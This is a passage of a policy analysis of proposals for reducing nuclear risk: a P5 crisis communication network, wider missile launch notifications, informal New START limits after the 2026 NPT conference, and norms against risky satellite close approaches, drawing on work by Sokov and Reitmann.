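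The argument applies best to missiles for use within a region such as Europe or East Asia. Almost all intercontinental missiles still carry nuclear warheads, so a treaty that counts them would still be useful. But Russia and China like dual-capable missiles because using one design for nuclear and conventional warheads saves money on development, production and training, and Sokov and his co-authors think the United States may do the same.

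### Reimagining Risk Reduction

The February 2025 report is about what governments could do while such treaties are out of reach. Sokov wrote it with Sahil Shah of the Institute for Security and Technology, David Santoro of the Pacific Forum and Miles Pomper of CNS. The Swiss and German foreign ministries paid for it.

The Center's work on reducing nuclear risk starts from measures that grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Washington and Moscow had trouble communicating quickly and privately. The two governments set up a hotline the following year, originally a telegraph circuit. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other about certain missile launches and about malfunctions in their warning systems. In 1988 they promised at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in both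 countries that year, transmit these notices and check every two hours that the line is working.

These steps addressed the danger that one side would mistake something harmless for a surprise nuclear attack. That danger outlasted the Cold War. In the 1990s the Russian warning system misidentified a Norwegian research rocket whose path fitted one scenario for the start of an American attack. Russia activated its nuclear command system before its own officers recognized the mistake.

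Sokov and colleagues think a nuclear war is now more likely to start with a small conventional clash, perhaps one that an ally of a nuclear power begins. The old measures do little about this. Countries don't have to give notice of launching long-range cruise missiles, which have been a main weapon of conventional war since the early 1990s. The best communication links connect only Washington and Moscow, but a crisis today could involve four or five governments. AI adds the risk that a convincing message or video from a foreign leader is fake.

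#### The communication network

The proposed permanent network would connect all of the P5 around the clock, with common technical rules and protection against forged messages. Any member could contact one of the others or all of them at once. NATO headquarters, India and Pakistan could join later.

The advantage of a shared network over separate hotlines grows with the number of members. Connecting every pair of *n* parties by a private line takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, so five parties need 10. Adding NATO, India and Pakistan would bring the membership to eight and the number of lines to 28. In a shared network, each of the eight would need only one connection, with a backup.

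Members could ask about anything that worried them, instead of sending only the notices that a treaty lists. The 1987 agreement on the risk reduction centers already allows other messages as a sign of goodwill, and the United States used this provision on 11 September 2001 to explain its military precautions to Moscow. In July 2024, for example, Russia suspected that Washington had approved a secret Ukrainian operation. Before acting on this suspicion, Russia's defence minister called his American counterpart, who said he knew nothing about the operation.

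#### Wider notifications

The paper also recommends that governments give notice of launches of all ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whether from land, sea or air. The INF Treaty's threshold was 500 kilometres, but it covered only ground-launched missiles. The proposed threshold is lower because a ship can sail close to its target before firing. If this is too much at first, countries could begin by giving notice only of launches involving several missiles at once.

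Countries would also give notice of exercises, though they could announce surprise exercises six or twelve hours after they begin. They would also announce plans to move a large number of missiles, for example 100 or more, into a region.

Imagine two nuclear-armed rivals arguing over an island. One sends ships and bombers carrying 120 conventional missiles into the area, and the other detects them by satellite. Its generals know that 120 missiles could destroy their air defences and several command centres in an hour, and that some of the missiles might be nuclear. They advise the president to move the country's mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases so they will survive. The first country sees the nuclear missiles leave and concludes that its rival is preparing to use them.

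Now suppose that the first country had announced a week earlier that it would hold an exercise with about 120 missiles from Monday to Friday. The generals would still watch the ships, but they would have an innocent explanation and a way to test it. If they counted 250 missiles, or if the ships were still there on Saturday, they could ask why. A government planning an attack can lie about an exercise, as Russia did about its troops near Ukraine in early 2022, but the notice is still useful because the other side can check it against what happens.

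Notifications would work less well in a war. Russia warned the United States before it launched an Oreshnik missile at Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024, but it seems very unlikely to give notice of every cruise missile it fires at Ukraine, because the United States could pass the warning to the Ukrainians.

#### A culture of risk reduction

These measures would help only if governments used them. The paper therefore calls for a "risk reduction culture", meaning habits such as answering questions in a way that reduces the other side's worry, volunteering information about activities that may look threatening, and not asking for too much. This would require only enough trust to believe that the other side also wants to avoid war.

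This is the vaguest of their proposals and probably the most important. Russia's defence ministry refused American calls for several months after the 2022 invasion, and China has also refused calls from senior Americans. India did not call Pakistan after accidentally firing a missile into its territory in 2022. Its proponents hope that a connection that is always live would make such refusals impossible, but this is too optimistic, because an official can receive a message and decline to reply. They themselves doubt that the Americans would have got an answer from Moscow in 2022 through the risk reduction center, even though its line was working.

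#### Could it happen?

They write that the will to negotiate seriously is "virtually absent" in all five governments, and expect little progress while the war in Ukraine continues. Russia has used the fear of nuclear escalation to keep NATO from intervening directly, and measures that reduced that fear would make its threats less effective. They also criticise the United States for offering mainly to extend Cold War arrangements to more countries, which would leave out the weapons in which it and its allies are strongest.

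Risk reduction requires less of governments than arms control does, because none of them has to give up a weapon. The authors suggest starting with the communication network and using Track 2 meetings to work out the details before officials are ready to negotiate. They were somewhat encouraged that China, the United States and Russia all gave advance notice of missile launches in the autumn of 2024, although China had no formal agreement with Washington that required it.

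### Should root causes come first?

Russia and China object that technical measures do not address the causes of a conflict. Chinese officials have called such measures "conflict enablers". If a hotline makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, the United States may send more of them. China would prefer that the United States change its policies in Asia, and it wants the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

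The two governments made a similar case in May 2025, when they jointly declared that nuclear-weapon states should refrain from measures that create strategic risks and criticised the actions of "certain nuclear-weapon states" (CGTN, 2025). According to PIR Center's *The Spring Session of the Trialogue Club International* (2026), a speaker at a Moscow meeting in April 2026 argued that arms control must rest on "equal and indivisible security", and that the West's pursuit of decisive military advantage conflicts with this principle.

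The objection has some merit, since people do take more risks when they feel safer. But the disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan may last for decades, and an accident could happen before they are settled. The objection is also convenient for a government that benefits from its rival's fear.

Sokov and his co-authors answer it by pointing to American experience with the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. Moscow also wanted to agree on general principles before practical steps. Washington accepted some, most fully in the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, because it thought practical measures and limits on weapons were worth the vague language. Sokov and his co-authors suggest a similar bargain now, in which the P5 would issue a broad political statement, perhaps based on the five states' joint 2021 paper on risk reduction, while also working on notifications and communications.

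The comparison is more encouraging for Russia than for China. The Soviet Union was receptive to technical measures, had rough nuclear parity with the United States and broadly accepted the existing division of the world. China has a much smaller arsenal, regards secrecy as protection and wants to change the military situation in Asia. A promise of no first use is also too specific for diplomats to word vaguely, and Woolf and colleagues find that neither Washington nor Moscow is likely to consider it seriously. The authors also admit that the principles of the 1970s did not prevent the conflicts in Africa that helped end that period of better relations.

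American allies have their own worries about such a bargain. An article in Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* warns of "risk redistribution", in which the great powers make themselves safer by trading away the missile defences and American forces that smaller countries rely on.

The 2025 report also raises the hope that Russia, once it returned to risk reduction, might explain the benefits to China. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov has since given little reason to expect this, saying in TASS's *Russia not going to push China into arms control talks with US* that pressing Beijing to join three-way arms control talks is not in Russia's interests.

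### Keeping New START's limits informally

Three weeks before New START expired, Sokov (2026) recommended in *End of New START* that the United States accept Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. He did not think this would achieve much, because it would not restore inspections, the most valuable part of the treaty, and both countries were already working on weapons that would eventually change the balance. But those weapons would take several years to matter, so keeping the limits could make the near future slightly more predictable. Washington and Moscow had set a precedent in 1981, when they agreed to respect an earlier treaty that the United States had never ratified.

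Sokov's stronger argument was political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, and its members were due to meet in New York in April. He argued that a joint promise to keep some limits, preferably with a pledge to negotiate, might soften criticism at that meeting, and he saw "no discernible downsides" to making one.

Pavel Baev, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, took the opposite view the day after the treaty expired. He called Putin's offer disingenuous, an attempt to interest the Trump administration in something grander than the deadlocked talks on Ukraine. He also thought the treaty had become irrelevant because it had not slowed Russia's modernisation and left out China, the Oreshnik and Russia's shorter-range nuclear warheads, which are estimated to number between 1,000 and 2,000.

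Baev is probably right about at least part of the motive. Pavel Podvig, an exiled Russian specialist, said in Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) that Moscow values these treaties as proof of equal status with the United States, and that it would not worry much if the American arsenal grew from 1,550 warheads to 3,550. But an offer made for selfish reasons can still be worth accepting. The more serious objection is that the limits would have stopped Washington from deploying more warheads in response to China. Over a single year, this would have done little harm. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned that Russia could add warheads to its missiles much faster than the United States could.

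For the longer term Sokov listed what future agreements might have to cover:

- the forces of China, and probably those of Britain and France
- all nuclear warheads, including shorter-range ones and those in storage
- defences against long-range missiles
- long-range conventional weapons
- possibly weapons in space.

He thought a single treaty covering all this was unrealistic and expected several linked agreements. The list includes long-standing Russian demands as well as American ones, so each side would have to discuss weapons it would rather leave out. In the meantime, he prioritized secure links between Moscow and the other European nuclear capitals, London and Paris, and notifications when conventional strike forces gather.

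### What happened next

Washington never formally accepted the offer. Liang relays a report that in Abu Dhabi in February, American and Russian representatives discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. According to Kommersant, by August the two countries were not discussing the subject, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Russia's unilateral promise to respect the limits may have preserved some of the predictability that Sokov wanted, but it could not have the political effect of a joint announcement.

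In *P-5 Perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a preview of the New York conference, Sokov expected Russia to arrive in a stronger position than a year earlier, partly because the United States and Israel had attacked Iran and partly because New START had ended without even an informal understanding. He was right that Moscow could use the treaty's end against Washington. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China both criticised the United States for not taking up Putin's offer.

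The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, mainly because the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it. A joint promise on the old New START limits would probably not have resolved that dispute, though Sokov had claimed only that it would help somewhat. The conference president then sought agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

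Events at the conference also supported his low expectations of the P5. The United States, Britain and France called for talks among all five on stability and practical risk reduction. China's representative said his country had "no interest" in the American proposal for such talks and called it an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. Yet Flatoff and Kimball found that all five had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

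The Shenzhen declaration in November came closer to the bargain Sokov and his co-authors had proposed, but contained only the general half. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, contrasts its promise of a dialogue with the actual agreement to set up the risk reduction centers that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev could welcome in 1987. China's foreign minister said after the summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, Reuters reported. A communication network would be a suitable subject for the working-level talks, although Britain and France, which Sokov and his co-authors wanted in the network from the start, were not at the summit.

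## Preventing dangerous encounters and attacks in space

Nuclear deterrence depends on satellites whether or not anyone puts weapons in orbit. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch before radar can detect the missile, and communications satellites carry messages between leaders and nuclear forces. A state planning a first strike would have good reason to disable both, so the failure of either in a crisis can look like the start of a nuclear attack. The actual cause might be a technical fault or an attack aimed only at conventional forces that use the same satellites.

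The United States and the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons during the Space Race, as well as nuclear weapons in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Reitmann (2025) writes in *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* that governments have since been unable to agree on further rules for space security. Louis Reitmann wrote the Center's main publications on space, and much of this work is about rendezvous and proximity operations, in which one spacecraft manoeuvres close to another. Specialists call these operations uncooperative when the other spacecraft's operator has not agreed to them. According to Samson (2026) in *RPO Activities*, Chinese, Russian and American satellites regularly make uncoordinated approaches to other countries' satellites.

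### An approach to a warning satellite

Suppose a country has an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same point on the equator. A rival's satellite is 940 kilometres behind it, in an orbit 10 kilometres lower. Lower orbits are faster, so the rival's satellite gains about 94 kilometres a day. On the tenth day it arrives, unannounced, 10 kilometres below the warning satellite, fires its thrusters briefly and stays nearby.

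A spacecraft that approaches a warning satellite may be harmless. It could be testing its navigation or pausing on the way to another position. Secure World Foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (2025) lists inspection, refuelling, repair and debris removal among the civilian uses of the technology. The spacecraft could also be spying. Weeden notes in *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs* that states use close approaches to collect intelligence about other spacecraft, intercept signals, and conduct offensive and defensive military operations. Spying would leave the warning system working, but an attacker might jam the satellite's signals, blind its sensor with a laser or damage it with a robotic arm. An attacker might also wait nearby for an order.

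When a rival's satellite approaches a warning satellite, the warning satellite's owner can track its path but cannot see its purpose, which could change with one radio command. In peacetime the owner would probably protest and keep watching. In a crisis, moving the warning satellite would use fuel and might interrupt its coverage, and disabling the rival's satellite would be an attack. If the warning satellite then broke down by chance, the generals would suspect the rival and might put nuclear forces on alert, even though the rival's satellite had only been taking photographs.

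A country with several warning satellites and a network of radars could lose one satellite and still detect an attack, so an approach to one of them is less alarming than simultaneous approaches to several. The owner in this example also has ten days to ask what is going on. In a low orbit, where a satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, a satellite with the same 10-kilometre difference in height would close the same gap in about 15 hours.

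### Treaty or norms

The UN has discussed the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) since 1978. Russia and China want a treaty that bans weapons in space and the use or threat of force there. The United States has preferred to get more countries to join the existing space treaties and to add individual arms control and confidence-building measures. Britain has more recently led a campaign for norms of responsible behaviour, meaning voluntary rules about what states do in space rather than what weapons they own.

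Supporters of an early treaty argue that only binding guarantees can stop states from filling space with weapons. China's representative told a UN committee that "space war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Told Certain States Declaring Outer Space ‘a War-Fighting Domain’*. Russia and China also object to discussing how the laws of war would apply in space, because they think this could make fighting there seem legitimate.

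Russia and China also have a strategic reason to support the treaty. The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. If these worked, they could destroy nuclear missiles shortly after launch and weaken Russia's and China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Moscow had the same worry about American plans in the 1980s. The United States wants to remain free to improve its missile defences, and Reitmann thinks this is partly why it rejects the treaty.

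Critics of the treaty also have practical reasons for opposing it. The Russian and Chinese proposal has no system for checking compliance, and it would not deal with jamming, deliberately created debris or unwanted close approaches. Space weapons are hard to define, since a robotic arm that can repair a satellite can also break one. Many Western governments also do not trust Russia to interpret broad promises faithfully.

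The dispute has damaged one UN process after another. The United States would not accept a 2019 expert report that it thought was too close to a treaty. When Britain proposed a working group on norms, 163 countries voted for it, eight voted against and nine abstained, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. Russia and China both voted against. Russia said the resolution should focus on preventing an arms race rather than on space security in general, and in 2023 it blocked the group's report. The UN then set up two rival groups, one for each approach, before merging them into a single working group that runs from 2025 to 2028. That group took until July 2025 to adopt an agenda, which has two tracks.

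### Reitmann's proposal

Reitmann argues that states should address one threat at a time, alone or with partners, and choose whatever kind of agreement suits it, instead of waiting for one side to win. Reitmann published this "results-oriented and form-flexible" approach in September 2025. A ban on jamming would be hard to verify, so a voluntary promise might be enough. A binding ban on tests that destroy satellites with missiles fired from Earth might be possible, because everyone can see the debris.

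He wants states to combine these measures into "threat reduction pathways". Some would go step by step, from a declaration of principles to detailed rules and finally a treaty. Others would use several measures at once to address a problem. For close approaches, states might agree on when one becomes threatening, register their spacecraft more fully and improve communication in a crisis. He also suggests replacing the language of PAROS with "the protection of peaceful uses of space", a phrase not associated with either camp.

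States that favour norms would give up little under this plan. It deals with the behaviour that worries them, and the United States already says it would support a fair treaty that inspectors could verify. Russia and China would gain less, because better communication between satellite operators would not limit American interceptors. Reitmann replies that practical measures could help to prepare a treaty and that willing states could still promise not to put weapons in space. He points out that the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 led to a comprehensive one in 1996. But the United States, which Russia and China most want to bind, would be free not to make such a promise. If its interceptors were in orbit before negotiations became serious, a treaty would require it to remove weapons it had already paid for.

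However, decades of insisting on a complete treaty have not stopped the interceptor programme either. Reitmann's proposal does not resolve the dispute, but it would let other countries do something useful while the dispute continues. Russia, China and the United States are most likely to accept it where all three face the same danger. Close approaches are a good example because each has satellites that the others could approach.

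Even the test ban may be harder to agree on than it seems. China, India, Russia and the United States have all shown that they can destroy a satellite with a missile from Earth, so a ban would restrict them less than a country still developing the weapon. At a meeting described in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Space Security Dialogue*, nobody opposed the American-led moratorium on such tests in principle, but some participants doubted the sincerity behind it.

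Britain's foreign ministry paid for Reitmann's paper. He explains American interests in the dispute as frankly as Russian ones, but a diplomat in Moscow could still suspect that Britain, the main sponsor of norms, was using the paper to promote them.

### What the Space Norms Atlas counted

For *The Space Norms Atlas*, Reitmann (2026) went through the reports, statements, presentations and working papers from 13 years of UN discussions, beginning in 2012, to find out what governments had already suggested. He collected more than 1,200 data points and sorted them into about 150 proposed norms, in categories such as non-interference, restraint and transparency. The atlas shows which norms have significant support and which have appeared in documents that states adopted by consensus. It also compares how states have worded the same idea.

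One proposal directly concerns nuclear war. In *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats*, Reitmann (2026) proposes draft text for the UN working group under which states should refrain from harmful interference with space systems where it "poses a high risk of escalation". The draft mentions satellites that warn of missile launches, serve nuclear command (NC3) or verify arms control agreements. It also covers military reconnaissance satellites and those that support dangerous installations such as nuclear power plants.

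For this norm, Reitmann cites a joint paper by Germany and the Philippines, an Irish statement, the US Space Command's rules for responsible behaviour and the International Committee of the Red Cross. He lists no states against it. Russia and China's votes against the working group on norms do not show that they oppose this particular norm. Reitmann also cites the 2024 report of a UN expert group that Russia and China had sponsored, but it is weak evidence of their support because the experts adopted it with a note that they had not sought a common view on everything in it.

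The norm would be difficult to apply in a war. Reconnaissance satellites help armies find targets, so a country under attack would be reluctant to leave its enemy's satellites alone. Governments might also have to reveal which satellites relay nuclear orders so that rivals know which ones to avoid. And it is unclear whether a satellite counts as interfering with another if it stays 10 kilometres away and does nothing.

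Counting statements can show which ideas recur and who proposed them, but it measures agreement much less well. The atlas averages about eight data points per norm, while the UN has 193 members. Only 16 states, six of them developing countries, had contributed to more than one of the UN processes, according to VCDNP's *Launch Event* (2026). A state that says nothing may agree, object or have no diplomat available to attend. There was also less support for norms on non-interference and military restraint, which matter most for nuclear stability. Nearly all the proposals on the laws of war came from civil society.

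Reitmann says the data demonstrate that norms are emerging whether or not all states agree to pursue them. This is true if a norm is an idea that several governments have proposed, but it goes too far if a norm is a rule that governments feel they must follow, because their statements alone cannot establish that. Their later actions are better evidence, and the most encouraging example is that there have been no destructive missile tests since 2021.

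### From the Geneva workshop to the UN

The Center tried out Reitmann's approach in Geneva on 25 and 26 September 2025, with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy as its partner. Officials from 18 countries, outside experts and space companies split into small groups and worked on close approaches. Reitmann (2025), in *Unlocking Progress on PAROS*, reports several measures that they came up with:

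- Countries would announce planned rendezvous between their own spacecraft and publish the flight plan, so that others could check it.
- Each country would say how close a foreign spacecraft could come, in low, medium and geostationary orbits, before it felt threatened.
- Satellite operators would provide a contact point and hold regular hotline exercises.
- Countries would promise not to make unauthorised rendezvous with foreign objects.

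In the example of the warning satellite, the first measure would not help, because it covers only meetings between a country's own spacecraft. If the owner had announced a threat distance of 100 kilometres, both sides would know when the rival crossed it, shortly before the end of the ninth day. The owner could then call the rival's operator, who would have practised answering. The call would give an innocent operator an easy way to explain itself or turn back, though a hostile one could lie. The disadvantage is that the rival would also learn from the announcement how close it could safely come. The promise to stay away would reduce the danger most, but countries that spy on one another's satellites have the least reason to make it.

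The participants thought that the announcements could follow the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a voluntary 2002 agreement under which states, now numbering 145, limit the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction and give notice of launches. At an event on the Code that the Center co-hosted in Vienna on 28 May 2026, speakers said that commercial rockets and intercontinental missiles now regularly take off from the same sites within hours of each other (VCDNP, 2026). They suggested extending the notices to reusable rockets and making smaller launch companies aware of what their governments have promised. However, launch notices give little information about what a satellite will do in orbit.

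It is not publicly known whether Russian or Chinese officials attended the Geneva workshop. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear without saying who said it, and the Center did not name the 18 countries. VCDNP's *The Next Chapter in PAROS* (2025) lists speakers who included officials from Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Philippines, but nobody from a Russian or Chinese institution.

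The Center presented the results in New York on 24 October at an event with Britain during the meetings of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Carlos Foradori, the Argentine ambassador who chairs the PAROS working group, supported the idea of threat reduction pathways, according to VCDNP's *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025).

In July 2026 Reitmann gave the working group his draft text. It would protect warning satellites and require the other operator's agreement before any physical contact. Reitmann also wants states to publish the timing and path of close approaches in military exercises, to announce when a spacecraft will release a smaller one, and to make sure operators answer messages promptly.

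According to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), Pakistan and Canada also presented papers at the same event. Pakistan offered wording for both a treaty and voluntary norms. Canada explored a treaty against destructive missile tests and compared it to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which governments agreed to after failing to agree on something broader. The comparison works less well for close approaches, because other countries can observe them, as they can missile tests, but cannot observe the intention that makes an approach dangerous.

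The autumn meetings brought in more of the people who carry out or monitor such manoeuvres. In October 2026 VCDNP reported a three-day workshop in Geneva on uncooperative approaches, with experts from space commands, foreign ministries and industry. In November it reported a briefing to First Committee delegations with speakers from UK Space Command and Astroscale, a company that services satellites. Astroscale knows how these manoeuvres work but has a commercial interest in the rules. It expects defence contracts to provide more than half of its future revenue, according to VCDNP's *Connecting the Dots*. The Center's summaries do not list the countries that attended the workshop or identify who paid for either event. Britain's foreign ministry had funded the 2025 workshop, the atlas and the presentations at the UN in October 2025 and July 2026.

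The Center has not reported that any UN text has adopted its wording. The working group's recommendations are due in mid-2028, and until then the Center's drafts are suggestions that a government would have to take up. Britain's draft decision of October 2025, *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours* (UN General Assembly, 2025), asked only for the subject to be on the following year's agenda.
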